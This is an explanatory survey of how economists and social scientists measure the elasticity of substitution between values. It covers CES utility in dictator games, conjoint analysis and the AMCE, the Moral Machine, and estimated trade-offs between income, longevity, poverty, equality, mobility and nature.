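Inukai and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the CES function itself. The weight drops out in the Leontief limit, and it becomes hard to interpret well before that. Ada, Ben and Cleo all keep 80 percent when prices are equal, yet their weights are 0.94, 0.80 and 0.67. A person with σ = 0.1 would need a weight of about 0.999999 to keep the same share. At that elasticity, raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.75 sounds like a change from generous to selfish, but it only raises the share the person keeps at equal prices from 47 to 53 percent.

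So when σ is low, people who split almost equally can get very different weights, and people who clearly differ in selfishness can all get weights close to 1. Inukai and colleagues found both problems when they re-estimated the standard function for the 76 participants in the 2007 article, and they gave three participants as examples. Participant 16 chose nearly equal payoffs, keeping slightly more, and got a weight of 0.76. Participants 43 and 76 kept clearly different amounts, but their weights were 0.99 and 1.00.

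Their remedy is to keep the standard function when σ is above 1 and change how the weight enters when σ is below 1. With the sign of ρ adjusted to σ = 1/(1−ρ), the extended CES function is:

- U = (a·x^ρ + (1−a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ) if ρ > 0
- U = (a^(1−ρ)·x^ρ + (1−a)^(1−ρ)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ) if ρ < 0

At ρ = 0 it is Cobb–Douglas, as before. The effect of the change is easiest to see in the demand ratio for σ below 1:

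x/y = [a/(1−a)]·(p_y/p_x)^σ

The elasticity now applies only to the price, so a/(1−a) is the ratio of the payoffs at equal prices. Ada's weight becomes 0.80, the same as Ben's. As σ goes to 0, the payoffs stay in the ratio a/(1−a) whatever the price, so the function can describe a person who insists on a fixed unequal split. Inukai and colleagues keep the standard form above σ = 1. When σ is very large, the weight in that form determines the price at which a person switches from giving everything to keeping everything, and under their change it would no longer affect that price.

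With the extended function, the weights of participants 16, 43 and 76 become 0.53, 0.80 and 0.92, which is much closer to how their choices look on a graph. The estimate of σ can also change. Participant 45 kept nearly everything, so there is little evidence of how he or she responds to prices. The standard model still ruled out a σ below 1, because with a low σ almost every weight implies a nearly equal split. The extended model allowed a wide range of elasticities.

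Inukai and colleagues also argue that σ and ρ are poor measures for comparing people, because equal changes in either correspond to very unequal changes in behavior. They measured behavior by the average total that a person's choices paid to both sides. In a later sample of 687 Americans who made 50 choices on each of two occasions, nearly all the variation in this total occurred at elasticities below 5, though some estimates were far higher. To make the scale more even, they convert the logarithm of σ into a number τ between 0 and 1, using the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Leontief preferences have τ = 0, Cobb–Douglas 0.5 and perfect substitutes 1. Elasticities of 0.5 and 2 become 0.26 and 0.74. Two participants in the 2005 experiment had very different elasticities, 17 and 118, but their τ values are close, at 0.98 and almost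 1. How evenly τ tracks behavior depends partly on the prices in the experiment, so it is a convenient scale for this game rather than a natural unit.

### Does ρ measure a trade-off between equality and efficiency?

The labels "equality-focused" and "efficiency-focused" assume that ρ measures where a person falls between equalizing payoffs and maximizing their total. Inukai and colleagues contend that this scale is a product of the standard formula, in which everyone with a very low σ splits equally because the weight no longer affects the split. If the formula is changed so that the weight still matters, a low σ means only that the ratio of the payoffs barely responds to the price, whatever that ratio is. Ada, with a σ of 0.5, would count as equality-focused, though she never leaves the stranger with more than half of what she takes.

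Inukai and colleagues also point out that a researcher who started from the older variant of the CES function, in which the weight drops out for perfect substitutes instead, could just as well read a high σ as concern for equality. In their estimates, people with weights near 0.5 spent about equally on the two sides on average, but their τ values varied widely. They conclude that concern for equality and concern for efficiency are separate features of behavior, which the extended function measures with a and τ. They leave open whether people ever have to choose between equality and efficiency, which they say would take a different experimental design to study.

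The standard function can be defended on the grounds that it describes exactly the same set of demand curves as the other function. Inukai and colleagues prove that for any weight and elasticity in one function, there is a weight in the other that predicts the same choices with the same elasticity. A maximum-likelihood estimate of σ, like those in the 2005 paper, is therefore the same under either function. When Inukai and colleagues predicted held-out choices from the 2007 data, the typical errors of the two models differed on average by only about 0.0005, on a scale where the share runs from 0 to 1. The two models disagreed about participant 45's elasticity because the Bayesian method used to fit them begins by treating all weights from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and this assumption implies different behavior in the two functions.

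A researcher can also convert the standard weights, which are hard to interpret, into extended weights without collecting new data. For anyone with σ below 1, the extended weight is R/(1+R), and the 2005 paper lists R for every fitted participant. Participant 73, with a σ of 0.06, goes from a standard weight that rounds to 1.000 to an extended weight of 0.91. Participant 55 goes from 0.99 to 0.79.

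The equality–efficiency reading is also better supported for people who weight both payoffs equally. At a = 0.5 the two functions coincide, and the range from Leontief to perfect substitutes runs from always equalizing the payoffs to always maximizing their total. Average spending can be misleading, though. Participant 54 had a weight of 0.50 and divided spending fairly evenly over the whole experiment, but did so by giving everything away on some budgets and keeping everything on others. Since only one budget counted for payment, one person would have ended up with all the money. In the American sample, 330 people had weights that the data could not distinguish from 0.5, and Fisman and colleagues classed 120 of them as efficiency-focused and 63 as equality-focused. For the other two-thirds of the sample, the objection still applies, and "responds strongly to price" would be a more accurate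 label than "efficiency-focused".

Finally, ρ predicts behavior outside the game. In their 2016 paper, Fisman and colleagues found that people with a lower ρ were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and to identify as Democrats, after controlling for personal characteristics and state of residence. The weight predicted neither. They also cite a study of Yale law students in which those more focused on efficiency were more likely to go into corporate law, while those more focused on equality were more likely to work for nonprofits. These results show that ρ captures something stable enough to predict behavior in other settings, but it may not be a taste for equality. People who respond more to prices in general might also be more likely to choose corporate law.

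Choices about how to split money between two strangers help to separate these explanations, because they cannot reflect selfishness. In *Individual Preferences for Giving* and *Distinguishing Social Preferences from Preferences for Altruism*, participants divided money among themselves and two strangers at varying prices. The second paper reports that choices between the strangers also ranged from maximizing the total to equalizing the payoffs. People who favored efficiency when their own money was involved strongly tended to favor it between the strangers as well.

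## What does conjoint analysis reveal about substitution?

Nobody can price values such as national equality and press freedom, but a survey can describe two countries that differ in both and ask which is better. Conjoint analysis (also called a discrete choice experiment) uses such surveys. Respondents choose repeatedly between invented options that differ in several ways at once, and a statistical model estimates from their choices how much each difference matters. Marketing researchers have used the method since the early 1970s to design products and forecast demand. The results convert easily into rates of exchange, but they contain information about σ only if the researcher plans for it.

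### From design to data

The researcher first picks the attributes on which options can differ and a set of levels for each. A profile is an option with one level of every attribute. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, described presidential candidates by eight attributes. Age, for example, had six levels from 36 to 75, and military service had two. Each of 311 respondents saw six pairs of candidates and had to choose one from each pair (a forced choice). The attributes allow 186,624 different profiles, so the respondents saw at most 2 percent of them.

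A computer drew the levels at random, so older candidates were no richer on average than younger ones. This separates values that come bundled in real life. In a second experiment, on immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues excluded a few combinations as unrealistic, such as a research scientist with no college education. But a researcher who excludes a combination cannot learn about it without extra assumptions. The method also assumes that a choice does not depend on earlier pairs or on which profile appears on the left.

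Instead of fully randomizing profiles, many researchers outside political science use a small set chosen to estimate the effects as precisely as possible. They also keep surveys short. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) presents software that allows at most six attributes, with two to four levels each, because respondents tire quickly beyond six.

### Coefficients and rates of exchange

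Suppose a survey describes towns by their equality score, x, and their average income in thousands of dollars, y. A logit model fitted to the answers gives these invented coefficients:

V = 0.08x + 0.04y

The coefficients are the weights of the two attributes. A town with a score of 50 and an income of $50,000 has a V of 6, and a town with a score of 40 and an income of $60,000 has a V of 5.6. The difference of 0.4 means about 60 percent of respondents choose the first town.

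One point of equality adds 0.08 to V and $1,000 of income adds 0.04, so it takes $2,000 of income to make up for a lost point. This rate of exchange is the ratio of the coefficients, 0.08/0.04 = 2, in thousands of dollars per point. A town with an equality score of 40 would need an income of $70,000 to be as good as the first, and respondents would then split evenly between the two.

Noise in the answers cancels out of this ratio. If respondents were distracted and their answers were twice as noisy, the coefficients would be 0.04 and 0.02, and only 55 percent of respondents would choose the first town, but the ratio would still be 2. When the attribute in the denominator is money, the ratio is a willingness to pay.

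Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026), in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, calculated such ratios from an earlier survey in which 1,605 Americans each judged about 13 pairs of candidates for a state legislature. They used a neural network to predict each respondent's coefficients from characteristics such as ideology and education. On average, respondents would give up 93 percent of the benefit of having a candidate from their own party to avoid one who prosecutes journalists. Dividing the average coefficient for prosecuting journalists (−0.80) by the one for sharing the respondent's party (0.66) gives about 1.2, ignoring the sign, instead of 0.93. Acharya and colleagues warn that the ratio of the averages need not equal the average of the ratios when people's preferences differ.

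Estimating individual ratios also requires a lot of data, because the ratios become very large when the coefficient in the denominator is close to zero. *Estimands*, a guide to software for this method, recommends at least 5,000 respondents with ten choices each, and characteristics that account for more than half of the variation in preferences. The candidate survey had enough choices per person but fewer than a third of the recommended respondents, so 0.93 is a rough estimate.

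### Where the elasticity comes from

In the invented example, a point of equality is worth $2,000 in every town, however unequal or rich. The rate is constant because a linear utility always treats the values as perfect substitutes, whatever answers people give in the survey. The linear form is the usual starting point, though *Preference Measurement*, a chapter on marketing research, describes it as a special case of the random utility model.

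Acharya and colleagues also use the linear form to reanalyze a survey in which 2,000 Americans compared tax plans. Raising the tax rate on the lowest incomes by one percentage point lowered V by 0.043, and raising it on the highest incomes by one point increased V by 0.011. An increase of about four points at the top would therefore offset a one-point increase at the bottom. In the linear form, this ratio is the same whether the poorest currently pay nothing or 25 percent, although people may well object more to an increase from 25 percent than to one from zero.

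Suppose the researcher had instead entered both attributes of the towns as logarithms, V = b_x·ln(x) + b_y·ln(y). This utility function is Cobb–Douglas, so σ is 1 whatever the respondents choose.

Both forms belong to a larger family:

V = b_x·x^ρ/ρ + b_y·y^ρ/ρ

This function ranks options in the same order as a CES function with the same ρ. The linear form has a ρ of 1, and the logarithmic form is the limit as ρ approaches 0. A researcher who doesn't fix ρ in advance can estimate σ by finding the ρ that makes the observed choices most likely.

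The next table shows when respondents' choices can distinguish between three invented functions. All three have the same rate of $2,000 per point for a town with a score of 50 and an income of $50,000. The last three columns give the share of respondents who would choose another town over this one.

| Utility V | σ | Score 48, income $54,000 | Score 40, income $70,000 | Score 20, income $110,000 |
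|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08x + 0.04y | Infinite | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4·ln(x) + 2·ln(y) | 1 | 49.8% | 45% | 11% |
| −200/x − 100/y | 0.5 | 49.5% | 39% | 0.7% |

A researcher would need well over 100,000 answers to tell the linear form from the logarithmic one using towns like the one in the third column, but only a few dozen using towns like the one in the last column. The choice of function matters to anyone who uses the results. To make up for a fall in equality from 50 to 20, average income would have to reach $110,000 under the first function and $312,500 under the second, while no income would be enough under the third.

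### What a survey needs to measure σ

A survey can measure curvature only if its attributes have enough levels. Candidates in the legislature survey either prosecute journalists or don't, and either share the respondent's party or don't. Because each attribute has only two levels, the data show the relative size of the two effects but not how the rate of substitution changes as the attributes vary.

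If an attribute has three or more levels, the researcher can give each level its own coefficient, known as a part-worth. Suppose the equality scores in the survey are 20, 35, 50 and 65. If the logarithmic function in the table is right, V will rise by 2.24 from the first level to the second, then by 1.43 and then by 1.05. If the linear function is right, V will rise by 1.2 each time. Hainmueller and colleagues favor separate coefficients because a single formula for a continuous attribute such as income is often hard to justify. With part-worths for both attributes, the researcher can trace an indifference curve and calculate σ between points on it, provided that both scales are meaningful.

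A researcher who estimates separate coefficients is still assuming that a step in equality is worth the same at every level of income. Adding an interaction term, c·x·y, to the linear form relaxes this assumption. The rate of exchange becomes (b_x + c·y)/(b_y + c·x), which rises with income and falls with equality when c is positive. But the number of interactions grows quickly. Acharya and colleagues count p(p+1)/2 additional terms for p attribute levels, or 465 for the 30 levels in the legislature survey. *ConjointNet* (2025) instead trains a neural network to find non-linear interactions in the raw choices. Such a network has no parameter for σ, so the researcher would have to calculate its rate of exchange at several points and compare the results.

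The profiles must also vary both values together, and some must combine a lot of one value with little of the other. Designers are most tempted to exclude these combinations as unrealistic.

A common shortcut is to ask people to compare an amount of one good thing with an amount of another, each on its own. Suppose someone says that curing 100 people of blindness is exactly as good as freeing 20 innocent prisoners. This fixes one point of indifference, which is often what the researcher wanted. But a CES function with any ρ above zero can fit the answer, given the right weight. If cures and releases are perfect substitutes, a program with 50 cures and 10 releases is as good as either original program. If σ is 2, the mixed program is as good as 200 cures. To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to ask about a mixed program.

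More questions of the same kind don't help. If f(N) is the worth of N cures and g(M) the worth of M releases, each answer shows whether f(N) is larger than g(M). Applying any increasing function to both f and g leaves all these answers unchanged, yet it changes how much a mixture is worth. (In a logit model, the shares of people choosing each option do seem to pin down the shapes of f and g. But this depends on assuming that the noise is equally large for 10 cures and for 10,000, and that the two values simply add up in a mixture.)

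### The average marginal component effect

Political scientists usually report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes from one level to another. The AMCE involves no utility function. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed it because they wanted estimates that would hold whether respondents maximize utility or follow a rule of thumb. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) still lists it among the most common targets of conjoint studies.

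The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a candidate's wealth is the average difference in the chance of being chosen between a rich candidate and a poor one who are otherwise identical and face the same opponent. The average covers all combinations of the other attributes and all opponents, weighted by how often each occurs. If the computer drew every attribute independently, the estimate is the share of rich profiles that respondents chose minus the share of poor profiles they chose.

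An average marginal component effect (AMCE) averages an attribute's effect over everything else that varies, so it is not a rate of exchange between attributes. If an attribute has several levels, its AMCEs can show that gains near the bottom of the scale matter more than gains near the top. But if equality matters more in rich towns than in poor ones, the AMCE for equality won't show it, because it averages over both. The AMCE also depends on which profiles the researcher chose to show.

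*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mainly reports a closely related measure, the marginal mean, which is how often respondents chose a profile when it had a given level. Its 14,239 respondents each judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Safety and innovation were levels of the same attribute, so a proposal could emphasize one or the other. The marginal means can show which emphasis people prefer, but not how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety.

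Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, object that researchers often read a positive AMCE as a sign that most people prefer the attribute. They show that it can indicate the opposite. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates:

- Three voters put the male Republican first, followed by the female Republican, the male Democrat and the female Democrat.
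- Two voters put the female Democrat first, followed by the female Republican, the male Democrat and the male Republican.

Between candidates of the same party, three of the five voters prefer the man. If every candidate faces every other, each of these three casts four votes for men and two for women, because party matters more to them than gender. The other two prefer women and care more about gender than party, so each casts one vote for men and five for women. Men win 14 of their 30 appearances and women win 16 of theirs, so the AMCE of being male is −1/15. It is negative even though most of the voters prefer men, because the AMCE mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity.

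Kirk Bansak, with Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, replied that this mixture is what makes the AMCE useful for studying elections. It equals the average effect of an attribute on a candidate's share of the vote, whatever the structure of voters' preferences. In their example, most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but candidates always differ in other ways, and the preference would hardly affect the result. Imai concludes that both sides make true claims about the AMCE and disagree only about which quantity is more useful.

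Estimates of trade-offs between values have to count intensity, because a rate of exchange compares intensities. But an average near zero could mean that people don't care about a value or that they are deeply divided over it. In another survey about candidates, Acharya and colleagues found that the average effect of gender was close to zero, yet their model predicted that 83 percent of respondents slightly preferred women. The average effect of empathy was also near zero, with 49 percent in favor of empathetic candidates and 51 percent against. However, each respondent judged only three pairs, and *Estimands* recommends at least five for estimating such percentages.

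### Substitution between options

Economists also use "substitution" for a property of the logit model that is unrelated to σ. This property, independence of irrelevant alternatives, means that the odds of choosing A over B are e^(V_A − V_B) regardless of what other options are available.

Suppose people moving to a region split evenly between an equal town and a rich one. Then a second rich town opens, almost identical to the first. The logit model predicts that each town will attract a third of the newcomers. More likely, the two rich towns will share the half who wanted a rich town. The prediction fails because the model treats the noise for each option as independent, but someone with an unexplained liking for one rich town probably likes the other too.

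The assumption about noise determines how people switch between towns, and the form of V determines how they trade equality against income. A logit model has independence of irrelevant alternatives whether V is linear (σ is infinite) or logarithmic (σ is 1). Other models allow correlated noise between similar options, which can correct the prediction about the towns without changing σ. This prediction problem doesn't arise when a survey offers only two profiles at a time.

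### The Moral Machine

The best-known conjoint study of moral attributes is the Moral Machine, a website about accidents involving self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed an unavoidable accident with two possible outcomes, depending on whether the car swerved or stayed on course, and visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable. A full session had 13 dilemmas.

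The dilemmas varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, pedestrians crossing legally or illegally, fit or less fit, and high or low social status. The researchers calculated an AMCE for each. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reports that the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for humans over pets was 0.58, meaning that humans were 58 percentage points more likely to be spared.

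These effects rank the factors by priority, but they are not rates of exchange. One visitor might save a child over any number of old people, while another might save a child over one old person but not over two. Both would save the child in a dilemma between one child and one old person. To tell them apart, we need dilemmas that vary age and number together, and an analysis that doesn't average over the numbers. Since the Moral Machine varied group sizes, its raw data may contain some of this information.

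An elasticity would be harder to extract, because it measures how the rate of exchange changes with the amounts being traded, and most of the nine factors are categories with no amounts. For example, a pedestrian crosses legally or illegally, and a car swerves or stays on course. Later users of the data have also looked for priorities. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* examines 51,122 people who answered all 13 dilemmas and counts how often each followed or disregarded the principles of several moral theories. The counts show which theory a person's choices resemble most, but not how much of one principle the person would give up for another.

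Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, question even some of the priorities, arguing that the apparent wish to treat human lives unequally comes from the forced choice between two groups. In their studies, which used a revised format, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to treat lives equally, regardless of gender, age or status. Moral Machine visitors who held this view could not express it when choosing between a man and a woman. If many of them used gender only to break the tie, their answers would produce a nonzero AMCE for gender even though none of them would give up a single life to favor one gender.

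## What rates of exchange have been measured between important values?

Researchers have measured how much income people would give up for a longer life, a more equal society or a cleaner environment. Nearly all of the results are rates of exchange, and researchers usually chose in advance the formula for how the rate changes with scarcity. An exception is nature against consumption, where economists have used differences in income to estimate σ itself.

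### Years of life and years in poverty

Closing businesses in a pandemic can save lives but also push families into poverty. Economists usually weigh such losses using the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, note that many people find a price on life repugnant and that this value applies only to small changes. They instead compare years of life lost with years spent in poverty.

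The measure θ is the fraction of a year's value that a person loses by being poor that year. Losing one year of life is therefore as bad as spending 1/θ years in poverty, or two years if θ is 0.5.

Nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States took the survey online in 2024 and 2025. They imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in D years. A drug would give them N more years, but they would spend the rest of their lives below their country's poverty line. Without the drug, they would have D years worth 1 each. With it, they would have D + N years worth 1 − θ each. Ignoring any discounting of the future, the drug is the better choice if

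(D + N)(1 − θ) > D, or equivalently θ < N/(D + N)

Someone with 10 years left who accepts 10 more in poverty therefore has a θ below 0.5. The researchers varied D and N at random and derived the distribution of θ from the share of people who accepted at each threshold.

The median was 0.95 and the mean 0.71. Country medians ranged from 0.64 in Nigeria to 0.97 in Colombia. Decerf and colleagues conclude that a year of life is worth between one and two years in poverty, and suggest 1.33 years (θ = 0.75) as a middle value.

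The median θ of 0.95 is remarkably high, since it means that poverty takes away 95 percent of a year's value. The most generous offer in the 2025 wave, 40 extra years for someone with 4 years left, tests whether θ is below 0.91. The median in that wave was also 0.95, so more than half of the people who received this offer must have turned it down. If a year's value were proportional to income, poverty would take away only 62 percent of it, because a typical non-poor person in the median country has about 2.6 times the income of a typical poor person. The loss would be smaller still if extra income matters less to people who already have more. For poverty to take away 95 percent, life must stop being worth living at an income just below that of the poor, and extra years in poverty are then almost no substitute for staying out of it.

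A different version of the question led to lower figures. When the drug cost half of a household's income, the median was 0.56 among people who said this would make them poor. Decerf and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because these people had less to lose than a typical non-poor household, and some may have expected to use savings or work more. The gap may also have arisen because people reacted to the word "poverty" as well as to the loss of income.

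The result is a rate of exchange over a large change in living standards. The formula adds up years, so it treats years in poverty and years of life lost as perfect substitutes. If losing one year of life is as bad as 1.33 years in poverty, losing ten must be as bad as 13.3. The survey data could help test this assumption. Someone with 10 years left who is offered 10 more faces the same threshold as someone with 20 years left who is offered 20 more, so similar groups of people should accept the two offers equally often.

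Decerf and colleagues also tried to calculate θ from existing estimates of the value of a statistical life. Those estimates are rates of exchange at people's current incomes, so the calculation needs an assumption about how quickly utility drops as income falls. Plausible assumptions produced values of θ from 0.04 to 0.94, which means a year of life could be worth anywhere from 25 years in poverty to barely more than one.

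### Income and length of life

Economists usually estimate the rate of exchange between income and longevity from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. This method works only if workers judge tiny risks of death correctly. In *Living Large or Long*, Chandra (2025) registered a survey that avoids probabilities. Respondents read pairs of invented life stories and say which life they would prefer for themselves.

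The survey described in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 template stories of three to five paragraphs, which cover a person's work, family, hobbies and death. In an illustrative story not used in the survey, a folk musician from Tennessee tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. A computer drew each character's age at death from 60 to 90, and an annual income within a third of a realistic figure for the occupation. The 3,050 respondents who passed the quality checks judged six pairs each in the spring of 2025, and 2,162 of them later judged six more.

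The statistical model explains each choice by the differences between the two stories in the logarithm of income and the logarithm of age at death. It also has a constant for each template, which captures everything else in the story. If b_L is the coefficient on longevity and b_Y the one on income, the rate of exchange is

(b_L/b_Y)·(income/age at death)

If b_L were twice b_Y, someone with an income of $80,000 a year and a lifespan of 80 years would give up $2,000 of annual income to live one year longer. Someone with half that income and the same lifespan would give up $1,000.

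This paper compares people's choices with those of a language model and scales all the human coefficients to 1, so it does not give dollar figures. Those are in a companion paper by the survey's designers, which was still an unpublished manuscript in April 2026. The scaled results still show how precise the human estimates are, with a standard error of 14 percent of the coefficient for income and 6 percent for longevity. If the two errors are independent, the rate of exchange between income and longevity is uncertain by about 30 percent in either direction. People also clearly avoided stories that mentioned hardship at work, but a sentence about good health had no detectable effect on their choices.

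Because income and longevity both enter as logarithms, σ is 1 by assumption. A researcher could refit the choices with ρ left free, but within a template the highest income is only about twice the lowest, and the longest life only one and a half times the shortest. The estimate of σ would also depend on where the longevity scale starts. Every character lived to at least 60, so a researcher could reasonably count only the years after that.

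Dividing a template's constant by the income coefficient gives the value of everything else in that life in terms of income. A value of 0.5 means that everything else is as good as having about 65 percent more income. This gives an income equivalent for family, friendship and vocation, which have no natural units, but only for all of them combined. With 28 templates, Abdel Haq and colleagues could not estimate their separate values.

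### Aspects of well-being

Benjamin and colleagues valued such parts one at a time, in points on their 0–100 scale instead of dollars. They collected over a million choices from 3,358 respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of the 126 aspects of well-being, they estimated the logarithm of the utility that one more point adds. The difference between two of these logarithms gives a rate of exchange. If the difference is 0.7, one point of the first aspect is worth about two points of the second.

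Respondents valued a one-point increase most for concrete things such as family well-being, financial security and health. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that current theories of well-being may give too much weight to abstract concepts such as happiness and life satisfaction.

These rates of exchange apply at people's current levels and depend on what respondents take a point to mean. In the study, a significant part of the variation in preferences was related to how much of each aspect people already had. This could be because an extra point matters more to someone who has few, as a finite σ would imply, or because people who care a lot about something, such as family, arrange their lives to have more of it. Researchers would have to change the levels for the same person to distinguish these explanations.

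### Equality, mobility and average income

People who say they want a more equal country may also believe that equality makes a country richer or poorer. To separate that preference from that belief, Lara and Shores, in *Measuring Preferences for Income Equality and Income Mobility*, asked 1,249 Americans to choose between invented societies in a conjoint survey. Respondents saw each society's average income, the incomes of the bottom fifth, middle three-fifths and top fifth of households, and the 90/10 ratio, here the top income divided by the bottom one. They also saw its mobility, the percentage of children born into the bottom fifth who leave it as adults. The researchers took these figures from real differences between American regions.

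On average, respondents would give up $2,744 of average income to lower the 90/10 ratio by one unit, and $1,228 to raise mobility by one percentage point. By these figures, lowering the ratio by one unit is worth about as much as raising mobility by 2.2 percentage points.

Self-interest does not seem to explain the answers. Most respondents were told they would never live in the societies they were choosing between, while the rest were told they might. Both groups had nearly the same rates of exchange. Respondents' own incomes also made little difference.

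People mostly wanted to help the poor and were largely indifferent to the incomes of the rich. They would accept a $4,414 loss in the middle income for a $1,000 gain in the bottom income, but only a $56 loss for the same gain at the top. The middle group is three times as large as the bottom group, so taken literally, they would accept a total loss of about $13 to the middle for every dollar the bottom gained. Respondents may not have thought about the sizes of the groups.

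These are rates of exchange. The utility function is Cobb–Douglas, with a negative weight on the 90/10 ratio, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between income and mobility is again 1 by assumption.

The same functional form, rather than the data, determines how the value of reducing inequality changes with its level. If lowering the ratio by one unit is worth $2,744 when the ratio is 12, then at the same average income it is worth $5,488 when the ratio is 6 and $1,372 when it is 24. People seem to care less about each unit of inequality the more of it there is. But if we instead measure equality by the bottom income as a fraction of the top one, so that a ratio of 12 becomes 1/12, the same utility function implies that people will pay more for a given gain in equality when equality is scarce, and σ is 1.

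Lara and Shores report that the logarithmic form looks reasonable when compared with simpler estimates that don't assume it. Their design could also be used to estimate σ directly, since most attributes had nine levels, drawn at random by a computer. But the levels stay within the range of American regions, so the data provide little evidence about a society with twice the inequality of the United States.

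The rates also depend on how the questions are asked. In a second task, each respondent chose three times between a fixed society and a more equal or more mobile one, with the cost adjusted after each answer. More than half would give up at least $1,932 for a point of mobility, compared with $1,228 in the main task with the same people.

### Nature and consumption

Nobody can buy a cleaner atmosphere for their own household, so economists can't estimate σ for most of nature with the budget experiments they use for money. Instead, they use households' lack of control over nature to estimate it.

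Let x be the amount of nature and y a household's consumption. Under a CES function, the amount of consumption the household would give up for a little more nature is

willingness to pay = [a/(1−a)]·(y/x)^(1/σ)

If the household becomes richer, y rises but x stays the same. Taking logarithms and collecting everything that doesn't change into a constant gives

ln(willingness to pay) = constant + (1/σ)·ln(y)

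The slope, 1/σ, is the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when consumption rises by one percent. If consumption rises in proportion to income, the slope is also the income elasticity of willingness to pay. When income doubles, willingness to pay doubles if σ is 1 and quadruples if σ is 0.5. It rises by 41 percent if σ is 2, and not at all if nature and consumption are perfect substitutes.

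In *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025) used this relationship, which they credit to Ebert (2003). They took 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 studies in 74 countries. The studies surveyed people on what they would pay for a specific environmental benefit, such as protecting a forest or cleaning up the air. They fitted a line to the logarithms of income and willingness to pay, controlling for the type of benefit and how each survey was run.

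The income elasticity was 0.59 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72), which corresponds to a σ of 1.70 (1.38 to 2.22). Nature and consumption count as substitutes because σ is above 1, but they are far from perfect substitutes. The next table converts some of the paper's other income elasticities to σ in the same way.

| Sample | Income elasticity | σ |
|---|---|---|
| All studies, main estimate | 0.59 | 1.70 |
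| All studies, with hardly any controls | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Climate regulation | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| Spiritual and religious values | 0.87 | 1.1 |
| Asia | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Europe | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| Quarter of the data with the lowest incomes | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Quarter of the data with the highest incomes | 1.91 | 0.52 |

People appear to find spiritual and religious benefits harder to replace than water purification, but both estimates are too imprecise to be sure. In the last row, nature appears to become a complement to consumption for the rich. If so, σ is not constant and the CES function is wrong. But the evidence is weak. The interval for σ in the richest quarter runs from about 0.3 to 1.2, and when Drupp and colleagues split the data into a richer and a poorer half, the income elasticities were almost equal (0.71 and 0.68).

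The derivation describes one household that gets richer, but the data come from different groups of people. Rich and poor countries may differ in how much they care about nature and in how much of it they have. If richer places have less nature left, people there will pay more for it partly because it is scarce. The controls do not include the amount of nature in each place, so the line will then be too steep and the estimate of σ too low. The estimate could also be too high. Drupp and colleagues cite an argument that answers in such surveys depend too little on income, because respondents anchor on amounts that the survey suggests. In that case, the true σ is lower than 1.70.

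The income elasticity estimate of 0.59 is more secure than the σ estimate of 1.70, because nature has no natural unit. The elasticity doesn't depend on the choice of unit, since the amount of nature stays fixed in the derivation. It measures only how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Converting it into σ requires assuming that nature has the same exponent as consumption in the utility function, which can be true on one scale for nature and false on another.

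Under CES, the price of nature relative to consumption grows each year by 1/σ times consumption's growth rate minus nature's. From 1993 to 2016, income per person worldwide grew by 1.82 percent a year. Drupp and colleagues averaged five indicators, ranging from forest area (−0.11 percent) to an index of wildlife populations (−2.84 percent), and estimate that nature declined by 1.01 percent a year. The difference is 2.83 percentage points, and multiplying it by a 1/σ of 0.59 gives a price rise of about 1.7 percent a year. At that rate, the value of a given piece of nature doubles in about 42 years.

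σ has a large effect over such periods. The World Bank's accounts calculate the non-timber value of forests as if people's willingness to pay would stay constant for 100 years, which in this model means that forests and consumption are perfect substitutes. Starting from the same willingness to pay today, the value should be 40 percent higher with the income elasticity of 0.66 that Drupp and colleagues estimate for forests, 72 percent higher with a σ of 1, and about 280 percent higher with a σ of 0.5.

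### Substitutes, complements and disagreement

The table below includes the dictator games for comparison, since they are the other case in which researchers estimated σ.

| Pair | Rate of exchange | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life and years out of poverty | 1 to 2 years in poverty per year of life | Infinite, by assumption |
| Income and length of life | Dollar figures unpublished as of April 2026 | 1, by assumption |
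| Aspects of well-being | Points of one aspect per point of another | Not estimated |
| Average income and equality | $2,744 per unit of the 90/10 ratio | 1, by assumption |
| Average income and mobility | $1,228 per percentage point | 1, by assumption |
| Consumption and nature | Differs between benefits | 1.70, estimated |
| Own money and a stranger's money | Differs between people | Median of 1.17 for students and 0.84 for a broader American sample, estimated |

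The estimated elasticities are all fairly close to 1, so Cobb–Douglas is not an absurd default for the other pairs. Governments sometimes make the same assumption. For example, British guidance on air pollution has assumed that the amount people would pay to avoid damage to their health grows in proportion to their income, which implies a σ of 1 between health and consumption. But the estimates cover two very different pairs, and they provide little evidence about equality or length of life.

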